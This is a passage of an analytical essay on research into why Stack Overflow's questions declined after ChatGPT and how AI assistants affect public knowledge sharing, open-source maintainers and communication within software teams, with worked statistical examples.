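Stack Overflow is far larger than the others, so it would make no sense to subtract one site's lost posts from another's. The researchers compared proportional changes instead, using natural logarithms. In its simplest form, their model is

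log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, 0 otherwise)

The site effect accounts for differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for anything that affects every site at once, such as Christmas. The coefficient β measures what remains after accounting for both.

Suppose weekly posts fall from 60,000 to 40,000 on Stack Overflow and from 1,000 to 900 on a comparison site. The logarithm falls by 0.405 on Stack Overflow and by 0.105 on the other site, so β is −0.300. As a percentage, this is a fall of 26%, because 1 − e^(−0.300) is 0.26. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer. If Stack Overflow had shrunk by a tenth like the other site, it would have had 54,000 posts, and 40,000 is 26% fewer.

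In the 2023 paper, the real β was −0.170, and

1 − e^(−0.170) = 0.156

so Stack Overflow had 15.6% fewer posts than the comparison predicted. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), has a β of −0.163, or 15.0%. Both figures are averages over roughly six months in which more and more people began using ChatGPT. The estimated effect grew during that time and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

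The standard error in the published version implies a range of roughly 5% to 24% for the average fall. For questions alone, the estimate is about 10%, and the range just includes zero. People who quote the 25% as a fall in questions therefore overstate the finding.

### How convincing is the comparison?

Stack Overflow may already have been declining faster than the other sites. To account for this, the 2023 paper used data from 2019 onwards and gave each site its own trend line. The main estimate in the 2024 version uses data from January 2022 onwards and has no separate trends. The two estimates are almost the same, so a steady earlier decline is unlikely to explain the result.

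Differences between programming languages also suggest that AI contributed to the decline. Across 69 languages, posts tended to fall more for languages with more projects on GitHub (a correlation of −0.45). Python and JavaScript had some of the largest declines. ChatGPT's training data included more code in these languages, so it was probably better at answering questions about them. Annoyance with Stack Overflow's moderators would not obviously produce this pattern.

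Evidence about individual programmers is weaker. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, ChatGPT users were only about 0.8 percentage points less likely to post at least weekly than otherwise similar non-users. The survey also probably missed many programmers who had left the site.

Some programmers in Russia and China got around the restrictions on ChatGPT, and some mathematicians surely tried it. If they posted less as a result, activity on the comparison sites fell too, and the true effect on Stack Overflow was larger than the estimate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore treat their 25% estimate as a lower bound.

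An event that affected only Stack Overflow at the same time would bias the estimate the other way. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg cites the 2023 moderators' strike and changes to the site's policy on AI-written content, and concludes that AI alone can't account for the fall since 2022. But the strike began in June 2023, after the researchers' data ended. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its release, but removing them could hardly push the number of posts below its earlier level, because those answers would not have existed without ChatGPT.

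### Other estimates of the early effect

Several other groups have studied the same period with different methods. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) review some of their results in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* and find that these results differ by a factor of ten.

Burtch, Lee and Chen estimated that posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, the 20% estimate came from comparing each community with itself a year earlier, which does not remove a long-running trend. Stack Overflow lost about 15% of its questions a year between 2020 and 2022, so this kind of comparison could show a large fall even if nothing had changed in November 2022.

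Xue and others compared parts of Stack Overflow with each other and found an average decline in questions of 14%, growing to 27.9%. An earlier version, presented at a 2023 conference, estimated a decline of 2.6%. If the parts used for comparison also lost questions to ChatGPT, this method would understate the effect.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes work by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who separated Stack Overflow questions on topics the site already covered from those on new topics. Posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch.

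These studies measure different things, so the closeness of 13.4%, 14% and 15% is partly a coincidence. But they all found a decline, and ChatGPT probably reduced the number of posts on Stack Overflow by between a tenth and a quarter in the first half-year.

### Strict moderation and a full library

Many programmers blame the site itself. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, questions began to decline in 2014, when Stack Overflow made its moderators much more efficient. They closed more questions, closed them faster and removed more of those they considered poor. Criticism grew from 2018, according to its article *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, because newcomers struggled to post questions that moderators would leave open. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

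The timing fits less well than it first appears. March 2014 was the busiest month, but 2016 was the busiest year, and people posted more than two million questions every year from 2013 to 2017. Moderation can also lower the count without discouraging anybody, because the Data Explorer shows a decline if users ask just as many questions but moderators delete more of them.

The Pragmatic Engineer dates a faster decline to June 2020. A few months earlier, the first pandemic lockdowns had produced a burst of questions from programmers who could no longer ask colleagues in person, so part of the later fall was a return to normal. Before ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on the site fell by about 9% a year when measured from 2019, compared with 15% a year when measured from 2020.

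Another explanation is saturation. If each question appears only once, as Spolsky intended, the site should need fewer new ones over time. In 2015, Ines did not post her encoding error, because somebody already had. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3% of posts are duplicates, but this is weak evidence against saturation, since a programmer who finds the old answer through Google never posts a duplicate. But new languages and new versions of old tools keep raising questions that old answers don't cover, so saturation should reduce the number of new questions without bringing it close to zero.

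The Pragmatic Engineer also faults the company for offering nothing to compete with Discord, a chat service where many programming groups meet, or with video tutorials. Questions now asked on Discord no longer appear in Stack Overflow's counts, but people may still be answering them.

These factors could explain a gradual decline before ChatGPT, but not why the decline became so much steeper within weeks of its release, since neither the moderators' behavior nor the size of the archive changed suddenly that winter. If hostility to newcomers had caused the steeper decline, newcomers should also have left first, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the reverse. Posts by first-time posters fell by about 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%. However, Burtch and his coauthors found a sharp fall among new users, and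 the disagreement remains unresolved.

Moderation could still have made ChatGPT's effect larger. Suppose that in 2023 Ines has a question that moderators may close. A year earlier she would have risked posting it because she had nowhere better to ask, but now she asks ChatGPT. She might still have posted it if the moderators were more welcoming. If so, ChatGPT and moderation were both necessary causes, and it makes no sense to attribute, for example, 70% of the lost question to one of them.

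### What happened on Reddit

If ChatGPT alone were enough to stop people from asking strangers for help, other sites should have lost users too. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this on Reddit, where thousands of communities have their own topics and moderators.

The study looked at 26 informational communities, where people ask practical questions about subjects such as law, personal finance, computer problems and health. Three were about programming. It compared these with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photographs that a chatbot can't replace.

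The study compared posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from December 2022 to May 2023. Using the same calendar months removes seasonal swings, such as a rush of tax questions in spring. Posts in the informational communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the rise may be due to chance, but the interval excludes any larger fall. An earlier study by Gao and Hahn reported an 8.3% decline in 17 Reddit advice communities.

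Ibrahim and Zaki then reran the whole analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates, which they call placebo dates. Since nothing happened on those dates, a sound comparison should find an average effect of about zero. These are the averages for the three kinds of community they studied, each relative to the hobby communities:

| Communities | After ChatGPT's launch | Average at the 66 placebo dates |
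|---|---|---|
| 26 informational | +5.1% | −0.4% |
| 29 for emotional support | −1.8% | +11.0% |
| 6 for idle curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% |

The curiosity communities, which include one where people ask for simple explanations of anything that interests them, fell by 18.3%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall (p = 0.002), but these communities had already been shrinking at almost exactly the same rate for years before ChatGPT. The support communities had been growing, and only the informational communities had kept pace with the hobby ones on average, so only the informational communities' result is a fair test of ChatGPT's effect.

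Even there, individual placebo dates produced estimates ranging from a 12% fall to a 10% rise, with nothing to cause either. The 3.4% limit therefore looks less secure than the confidence interval implies, and a real decline of about 5% is harder to rule out. Ibrahim and Zaki reply that the placebo dates overlap heavily, and that the spread among five dates that are more independent of each other is close to what the interval assumes.

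The number of posts could also have held steady because AI-written posts replaced human ones. To check, the researchers ran 274,411 posts through a program that scores how machine-like a text is. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose about two to three percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. A difference of about five points would be needed to hide a decline of 8.3%. For AI models whose writing is harder to detect, the margin of error extends past five points, so a hidden decline is unlikely but still possible. The researchers also scored 223,775 comments and found no extra rise in AI-written ones, although their programs could not reliably recognise comments by some newer models.

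By 2024–25, the number of posts in the informational communities had risen 24% since 2021–22 relative to the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute this increase to AI assistants, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began putting AI-written summaries above its search results that May. Either could have changed how many people reached Reddit. But if AI had driven many people away by then, something else would have had to more than offset that loss.

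### What the Reddit result means for Stack Overflow

The result shows that people did not simply stop asking each other questions online once a machine could answer them, but ChatGPT may still have harmed Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki limit their claims to Reddit and suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter rules may have led people to take borderline questions to an AI model instead.

ChatGPT was also comparatively good at programming from the start, and it is easy to test an answer by running the code. People asking about a divorce or a lump in the neck had more reason to want an answer from a person. Only three of the 26 communities were about programming, so programmers could have left without changing the average much, and there is no separate result for those three that would show it.

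The most useful comparison comes from Burtch, Lee and Chen, who studied software developer communities on both Stack Overflow and Reddit and found no decline on Reddit. Users of both sites had similar questions and access to the same chatbot, so something about Stack Overflow must have made it easier to abandon. The cause may have been its moderation, or its format, which discourages the back-and-forth that people enjoy on Reddit. However, some of the difference could be due to Stack Overflow's older decline, which their comparison with the previous year did not remove.

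Ibrahim and Zaki criticise earlier studies for lacking a comparison group that AI could not easily replace, measured over the same months. This is unfair to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who chose their four sites for that reason and compared them with Stack Overflow week by week. But because those sites are separate from Stack Overflow, the method would attribute any problem specific to Stack Overflow to ChatGPT. Running the same comparison on dozens of earlier dates would show how often Stack Overflow diverged from the other sites by 15% in six months without AI being the cause.

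### Why the early estimates say little about the later fall

The early effect was small compared with the later decline. Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022. If the monthly count had then fallen by 15% a year, the faster of the two rates before ChatGPT, it would still have been nearly 59,000 in September 2026. Reducing that by the full 25% that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated for posts leaves about 44,000. The actual count was 969, an average decline of about 71% a year.

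Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison at May 2023 because all four comparison sites were soon exposed to AI too. Companies in Russia and China began offering capable models, and models everywhere became good at mathematics. No later study has found a group of programmers without access to AI who could show what would have happened otherwise.

The evidence about the later fall is therefore circumstantial, but most of it suggests that AI was a cause. The decline grew steeper each year from 2023 to 2025, as AI models improved and moved from a separate chat window into programmers' editors. A programmer whose coding agent fixes an error before she sees it has no question to post. Stack Overflow also loosened its rules in 2025 and early 2026. If strict moderation had still been the main obstacle, the number of questions should have started to recover. But the site's bad reputation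 may have outlasted the strict rules, since few of the people who left would have known that the rules had changed.

A site's decline also drives people away, even if AI has no further effect. Experienced users write answers partly for recognition, and they get less of it when fewer people visit. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found signs of this in the first six months, when experienced and expert users cut back more on answering than on asking. The News International reports that a later study by Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. As they leave, questions wait longer for an answer, so fewer people post, and the remaining experts have even less reason to stay.

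AI may have started this cycle without directly causing every departure. A programmer who posts a question in 2026 and gets no reply for three days may give up on Stack Overflow even if she never liked asking AI.

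## What is lost when questions are no longer asked in public

When a programmer asks a question in public, most of the benefit may go to people she never meets. Economists call a benefit to outsiders a *positive externality* and expect people to provide too little of it, because whoever does the work doesn't receive the gain. Stack Overflow avoided this problem for years because a programmer who was stuck often had nowhere better to ask, so she posted for her own sake and later readers benefited too. An AI assistant now gives her an easier way to get unstuck, but the exchange leaves no public page for others to find.

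### What an answer is worth to later readers

The earlier cost formula, c + (1 − p)L, counted the time an answer takes and the expected cost of a hidden mistake. One more term brings in the later readers:

cost to everyone = c + (1 − p)L − ns

Here *n* is the number of later readers who use the answer, and *s* is the time it saves each of them compared with their next-best source.

Suppose Ines's firm upgrades to a new version of a payments library, and refunds start failing with an error that the documentation doesn't mention. An assistant takes 5 minutes and is right 80% of the time. A public question takes 30 minutes of her time and 15 of a stranger's, and the answer is right 90% of the time. A wrong answer wastes an hour. Including the expected time lost to wrong answers, the assistant takes 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes and the public question takes 45 + 0.1 × 60 = 51. But if the public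 answer saves 20 later readers ten minutes each, it saves 200 minutes in total, 149 more than it took. Ines will probably still ask the assistant, because those 200 minutes are saved by other people.

Four such readers would be enough to make the public question better overall. That was a small audience by Stack Overflow's standards. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers 23 million questions from 2008 to 2022, found one answer or comment for roughly every 55 page views (1.8%). Many visitors will not have found what they needed, so views overstate *n*.

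The value of *s* depends on what the readers would have done otherwise. If their assistants can already answer the question, Ines's page may save each of them one minute instead of ten. Twenty readers then save 20 minutes, which is less than the extra 34 minutes that posting takes, so Ines is right to ask in private. The public therefore loses very little when programmers stop posting questions about how to reverse a list, but it could lose a lot if nobody posts about the refund error.

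### Which questions disappeared

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), mostly from KAIST in South Korea, examined which kinds of question declined first on Stack Overflow. They studied 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages, posted between November 2020 and November 2025. To measure difficulty, they sampled 30 Python questions from each day, 54,600 in all, and had a language model label each one as basic, intermediate or advanced.

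Basic questions made up 33.5% of the sample on average before ChatGPT's release and about 6.7% three years later. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* also found that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially in the first six months.

The direction of the change is convincing, but its size is less certain. Han and colleagues checked the model's labels against the 124 questions, out of 324, on which four human judges agreed, so the check covered only the clearer cases. They also measured the complexity of the code people posted by counting decision points, such as conditions and loops. Across 13 languages, this measure ended up only about 4.9% above its earlier trend. Programmers may be asking about problems whose difficulty doesn't show in the code, or the model may be labelling questions as advanced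 partly because people now describe them in more technical language.

Han and colleagues also conclude that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in subjects where a lot of data already existed. They compared the most common fifth of tags, the subject labels that users attach to questions, with the rarest fifth. Among questions with common tags, the share of basic ones fell significantly faster after ChatGPT's release than before, by 0.13 percentage points a week. For rare tags, the change was 0.11 points and not statistically significant. The two estimates are nearly the same, and the second may have missed significance only because it was based on so few questions. Rare tags account for only about 0.2% of all tags that users attached.

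Their comparison of programming languages is better evidence that existing data matters. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts tended to fall more for widely used languages in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the comparison extends that pattern to three years. The number of questions a language had before ChatGPT explains about a quarter of the variation between languages, so other factors matter too.

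### The number of advanced questions also fell

A rising share of advanced questions is compatible with a falling number of them, because the total shrank so much. The site received about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and at most about 6,000 in November 2025, since PPC Land gives 6,040 for that September and a decline afterwards. Multiplying these totals by the shares from the KAIST study gives:

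| Difficulty | November 2022 | November 2025, at most | Decline, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,500 | 400 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 58,100 | 2,100 | 96% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 3,200 | 80% |

These figures are rough because the shares come from Python questions while the totals cover the whole site, and the published shares don't add up to exactly 100%. But no plausible correction would reverse the result. For the number of advanced questions to hold steady, the site would have needed about 30,000 questions in November 2025, five times as many as it received. Even if every question that month had been advanced, there would have been fewer advanced questions than in November 2022.

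Stack Overflow describes the change more favourably. In *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI*, Oh quotes the chief executive, Chandrasekar, as saying that almost all of the decline in early 2023 was in very simple questions and that complex ones still arrive "because there’s no other place". According to Slashdot, the company added in October 2026 that developers report asking more advanced questions. The typical question on the site has become harder, but programmers evidently now take most of their hard questions elsewhere.

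Chandrasekar's account fits the first months after ChatGPT's release better. Sharma and Li, who estimated the fall in questions on existing topics, also counted *novel* questions, those with a combination of tags nobody had used before. In the months after the launch, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, according to Knowledge at Wharton. After seven months they made up 40.9% of all questions, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. A new combination of tags is only a rough sign of a new problem, since a beginner can ask a simple question about an unusual combination of tools.

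That early resilience did not last. *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, a list of monthly counts by longtime contributor hopeseekr, gives about 64,000 questions for June 2023. If 40.9% of them were novel, that makes about 26,000 novel questions. In November 2025 the whole site received fewer than a quarter of that number, so even if every question was novel, the number of novel ones must have fallen by more than three-quarters. Novel questions are likely to have the largest *s*, because neither the archive nor an assistant has the answer yet.

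### How models learn about new tools

AI models learned part of their programming from this archive. Han and colleagues note that the first LLaMA models used posts from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, as did models trained on The Pile, a public text collection. If the refund error had appeared in 2021, somebody would probably have posted about it, and later models could have learned the answer. In 2026, a hundred programmers may each solve it privately with an agent. When Stack Overflow (2026) launched a site for agents, it gave the example of an agent in San Francisco spending 20 minutes on a bug that an agent in London had solved five minutes earlier. Sharma finds it ironic that AI companies need human data while their products are "thinning the source that created them".

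People usually reply that models can learn from other sources. The library's code is often public, and its makers publish documentation and lists of changes. An agent can run the refund code, read the error and try repairs until the tests pass. AI companies can also learn from their users' conversations. If a programmer comes back to complain that refunds still fail, that shows the first answer was wrong.

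The best evidence for this reply is that models kept improving while new questions on Stack Overflow dwindled. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in public software projects. The best model in an early 2024 comparison solved 1.96% of the problems, and by early 2026 a later model from the same family solved 74.2%. Over the same two years, new questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 a month to fewer than 3,000. Models evidently became much better at programming without a steady supply of new public questions.

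SWE-bench draws its problems from well-established Python projects, which older public questions cover thoroughly, so it can't show how well models handle a library that came out last month. A direct test would be to train two models on the same material, add recent public questions to the training data of only one, and compare them on tools released in the past year.

A model doesn't always have to learn about a new tool in training, because an agent can look things up. PPC Land reports that Google has opened about 40 million documents to AI tools through a service that updates its index every 24 hours, so an agent can find a change to a covered tool soon after somebody documents it. But documentation mostly describes how a tool should work, and the refund error isn't in it. An agent can use tests to confirm that a repair works on Ines's system, but they won't reveal that it fails with an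 older database her firm doesn't use. On Stack Overflow, someone with that database might have added a warning under the answer.

Stack Overflow argues that records of real failures and the fixes that worked are the hardest kind of data to produce artificially. The company has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells such data, but the refund example suggests its claim has some merit.

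Private conversations may well contain many of these failures and fixes, and an AI company that trains on them could fill the gap for its own models. Its smaller competitors would not have access to those conversations. Neither would the maintainers of the payments library, who would have learned from a public question that their refunds were broken. The knowledge would still exist, but a few companies would control it and outsiders could not correct it.

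### Selling the archive

Stack Overflow's owners have found a way to earn money from AI without many new questions on the site. According to Oh, the company's annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, to $115 million, and its yearly loss has shrunk from $84 million to $22 million, partly through mass layoffs. Most revenue now comes from business products, mainly a private knowledge platform that some 25,000 companies use. The company also licenses its archive to AI developers, and OpenAI became a partner in 2024.

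Licensing gives Stack Overflow an income from old answers, but the volunteers who wrote them aren't paid, and the money doesn't fund new ones. The archive also loses value as the tools it describes go out of date. According to PPC Land, the posts carry Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. This weakens the company's bargaining position. Reddit, which still gets many new posts, earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

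Investors seem to doubt that the archive can replace the community. The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company* reports that Prosus, the technology group that bought Stack Overflow in 2021, has written off 68% of the price it paid.

### Open-source projects that depend on visitors

*Open-source software* has code that anyone may use and change, usually for free. Many of its maintainers benefit only when users deal with them directly. Someone who visits the documentation may buy a paid extra or hire the maintainer as a consultant, and maintainers learn what to fix from bug reports. If an AI agent chooses and installs the software, the agent's user may not even know the project's name.

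Koren and colleagues built an economic model of this problem. In its main version, a maintainer earns money or recognition only from people who use the software directly. If a share *v* of users work through AI, the reward per user falls to 1 − *v* times its old level. AI also makes new software easier to write, which encourages people to start projects. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

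With the researchers' preferred numbers and *v* at 70%, the cost of developing software falls by about 12%, while the reward per user falls by 70%. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, the reward could fall only to

(1 − 0.7)^0.1 = 0.89

of its old level, a drop of 11%. In the long run, the number of packages that developers share falls by 70%, and their average quality falls too.

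These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 12% cost saving is calibrated to experiments in which older AI assistants raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%, and today's agents probably save much more. Many projects also have income that doesn't depend on visitors. Koren and colleagues note that large enterprises accounted for over 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022. In a version of the model where only professional developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, developers start more projects and the average quality of shared software rises.

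The clearest real case is Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Revenue fell about twice as much as visits, so lost visitors may not fully explain the loss of revenue. AI can also produce page designs that customers might once have bought.

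AI can also bring maintainers unwanted attention. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop" about invented flaws, which volunteers spent hours checking. There is less evidence about how AI affects ordinary collaboration. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found heavier AI use in less collaborative projects, but this may be because developers who work alone have more need for an assistant.

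### Ways to make questions public again

Koren and colleagues propose paying maintainers as Spotify pays musicians. AI companies already record what their agents install, so they could divide a fund among projects according to use. In their model, if all of a project's income depends on use and 70% of its users work through AI, each of those users would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user, so token payments would not be enough.

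In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) suggest an exchange without money between AI companies and forums. They think payments from the companies would make volunteers feel exploited. An AI company would collect questions that its model can't answer well and send a few to a forum. The forum would publish those that suit its members, and the company would learn from the answers.

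In simulations with real Stack Exchange posts, Fono and colleagues found that the model's side and the forum's side often wanted different questions. They assumed that a model gains most from text it finds hard to predict, and that a forum gains most from questions with many views. The model's side still obtained 51% to 63% of the benefit it could have had with full information, and the forum's side 58% to 70%, although neither side revealed its private preferences. The simulations used small models and assumed that people would answer the questions. Getting answers is the main difficulty on the real Stack Overflow, since many of the experts have left.

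Other proposals have agents do the writing. On Stack Overflow for Agents, which opened as a test version in June 2026, an agent first searches for an existing solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, which it is instructed to show to its user before publishing. Other agents and developers then report whether the solution worked and what they had to change. They earn reputation for these reports, not for posting. *cq exchange*, from Mozilla.ai, also lets agents share what they learn, in a public collection or privately within a group.

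This could change Ines's decision about the refund error. Her agent has already solved the problem, so publishing the solution would take her perhaps two minutes of reading instead of 30 minutes of writing. Even a small wish to help others might then be enough to persuade her, if her employer lets her share details of its payment system.

*Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (goncalovelosa, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow's existing members voted the platform's announcement down to minus 48. They may have judged the idea unfairly, but the site will need people like them. A repair can pass the agents' tests and still refund some customers twice, a mistake that someone who knows payment systems could notice.

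## Do software teams talk to and teach each other less?

Inside a company, too, a question can help people other than the one who asks it. When Ines asked Tomas about the accounts export, he learned that somebody was building on it. Many programmers now say they take such questions to AI instead, and some senior engineers say juniors come to them less often. There is much less evidence of what teams do, because most researchers have asked programmers about their conversations instead of counting the conversations.

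### Anthropic's engineers

When Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, many said they now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask colleagues. One sent 80–90% of questions to Claude. Another depended on the team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial and still talked to people about it.

The first of these employees also asked far more questions than before, so the percentage doesn't show how the number going to colleagues changed. Suppose Ines used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week. If she now asks 50 and takes 85% of them to an assistant, her colleagues still get 7 or 8. If she asks 80, they get 12, which is more than before.

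About half of those interviewed said they worked with their colleagues as much as ever. One still met people to share context and choose directions. Another said that building something and scheduling meetings about it used to take a few weeks, but could now be done in a session of a few hours, with colleagues in the room giving feedback. Others had less contact with colleagues. Some of them were glad not to take up a colleague's time, while one disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" in reply to a question.

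Several thought that mentoring had suffered. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but added that they got better answers and learned faster. If so, only the senior engineer lost something. But senior engineers who hear fewer questions also have less chance to notice what juniors have misunderstood.

The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that its employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits, but that bias can't easily explain their complaints about losing contact with each other. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people with strong opinions in either direction were probably more likely to volunteer. Of the 132 people surveyed, 68 responded to posts on internal chat channels and 64 to direct messages sent to 207 people, and the company interviewed the first 53 who came forward. Anthropic's staff also used AI more heavily than most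 programmers did in 2025, so "about half" is not an estimate for the industry.

Anthropic has since treated isolation as a problem. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, said her team had begun to feel lonely because everyone worked with agents so much (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*). The company started hackathons and lunches for pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, and Fung considered both successful.

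A company spokesperson said that pairing used to be about solving a hard problem together and is increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses the tools. Colleagues learn different things from each. At a lunch about using the tools, Ines might learn from Tomas how to divide a job among four agents, but she might not hear that the firm is about to replace the accounts system.

### Which questions colleagues still get

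Marie Salomon and others conducted the most detailed study of other companies. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?* summarises it. The researchers followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 days and collected 834 short reports, some during work and some at the end of the day. They interviewed 22 of them and then surveyed 131 other developers.

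In the survey, 51% said that they now ask AI for technical help they would once have asked a person for. One reason may be embarrassment, since 62% found it easier to ask AI without fear of looking foolish. They used AI and colleagues for different things:

| Purpose | Whom they asked | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| How to implement an algorithm | AI | 71% |
| Breaking down a task | AI | 60% |
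| Brainstorming options | AI | 59% |
| Clarifying business rules or requirements | Colleagues | 65% |
| How someone did something before | Colleagues | 50% |

This is consistent with the SAP field study, in which developers turned to AI sooner but found teammates' feedback slightly more helpful. Developers still seem to ask colleagues the questions that depend on tacit knowledge.

Only 28% of developers said that interruptions had dropped, while 32% disagreed and 40% were neutral. Interruptions should drop if half of all developers ask people for less technical help, but technical questions may have been a small part of what interrupted people, or faster coding may have given teams more to discuss. Developers did record fewer interruptions in reports they made during the working day, so the change may be real but too small for most people to notice when they look back. Developers whose teams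 had made AI a full part of their workflow were more likely to report fewer interruptions (p = 0.03).

*A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 professionals from four companies, held in February 2026. One intern said they asked AI for advice instead of colleagues and mostly worked alone as a result. A test team lead with 14 years' experience said people no longer exchanged much experience about code, and that they used to learn a lot that way. Another intern thought taking basic questions to AI was considerate because it saved experienced colleagues time and energy.

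Some of these teams also used AI together. In one, someone would open ChatGPT during a discussion so that everyone could see its suggestions. Unlike asking in private, this lets colleagues challenge a suggestion immediately. If Ines reads out an assistant's plan for retrying failed payments, Tomas can object that the bank sometimes loses its replies.

Ribeiro and colleagues would need to observe teams over time to confirm that mentoring has weakened. They recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, spoke only to people who used AI, and relied on participants' memories of how their teams used to work. Teams may also talk less because people now work from home.

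Still, other studies report similar accounts. Interviews with another 13 practitioners in *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI* (2024) had already shown people asking AI instead of co-workers, so coding agents did not start the habit. Salomon, Chin and colleagues (2025) found the same habit among software engineering students working in teams. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) found mixed views among developers at small Italian firms. One said that exploring an unfamiliar topic with AI first made talks with colleagues go better.

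### Surveys that found no decline

Two larger surveys give less reason for concern. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), more than 90% of developers reported no change in how often they had meetings, how long they spent in them, or how many work emails they wrote. The figures were nearly the same for people who used AI often and people who did not.

Meetings and emails are a poor measure of whether mentoring has declined, because a junior developer who stops asking colleagues about error messages still attends the Monday meeting. The survey would have been more useful if it had asked about chat messages and conversations at people's desks.

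For *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 152 software professionals in 28 countries about how they used AI and how often they consulted teammates for expertise. People who used AI with more discernment, meaning that they knew which tasks to give it and where their own knowledge was better, consulted teammates more often.

The relationship is weak. Its standardised coefficient, β, is about 0.25, so a developer who scored one standard deviation higher on discerning use scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consulting colleagues. With a single predictor, the square of β is the share of the variation that it explains:

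0.25² ≈ 0.06

Discerning use therefore accounts for about 6% of the differences in how often people consulted teammates. The three survey items about consulting teammates were also only weakly consistent with each other. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was about 0.4, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Annunziata and colleagues rely on another measure that is less affected by the small number of items, and the items narrowly passed it.

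This result does not show that using AI leads people to talk more. Everyone in the survey used AI at least about half the time, so there were no non-users to compare them with. Sensible people may also be better at using AI and at recognising when to ask Tomas. But if AI always replaced colleagues, the people who used it well would probably have consulted colleagues less, and they did not.

The survey also asked about coordination, such as keeping teammates informed and aligning work. How people used AI had no detectable relationship with how often they coordinated. Those who used AI more for coordination reported less fragmented communication (β = −0.41), perhaps because it helped them write documentation and summarise discussions. But each response is one person's impression of their team, and someone who likes AI may rate both their AI use and their team's communication more favourably.

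Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026), in *At What Cost?*, are more worried. They argue that programming could become faster but lonelier, and that juniors would suffer most because they learn by asking questions and working beside experienced colleagues. They add that developers usually ask for help when they don't know enough to judge the answer. If they ask only AI, nobody who knows better sees the answer before they use it. *At What Cost?* is a position paper without new data. It cites a literature review by Mohamed and colleagues, which found a gap in research on how AI affects communication between teammates.

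### What maintainers did when they got Copilot

The best evidence of behaviour comes from open-source projects, where much of the work is public. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), the Copilot study that found developers trying more programming languages, also measured how they divided their time between coding and dealing with other people. It used GitHub's decision to give free Copilot access to maintainers of its most important projects.

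GitHub ranked the projects by a secret formula and set a cutoff. A maintainer whose project ranked just inside the cutoff could have Copilot free, while one whose project ranked just outside had to pay. Since the two should otherwise be very similar, a sudden difference at the cutoff is probably due to the free offer. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity*. For each maintainer, the researchers fitted

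activity = β₀ + β₁ × eligible + β₂ × rank + β₃ × (eligible × rank) + error

where *eligible* is 1 for those who could have Copilot free and 0 for the others. The terms with *rank* allow activity to change gradually from better-ranked to worse-ranked projects, and β₁ is the jump at the cutoff.

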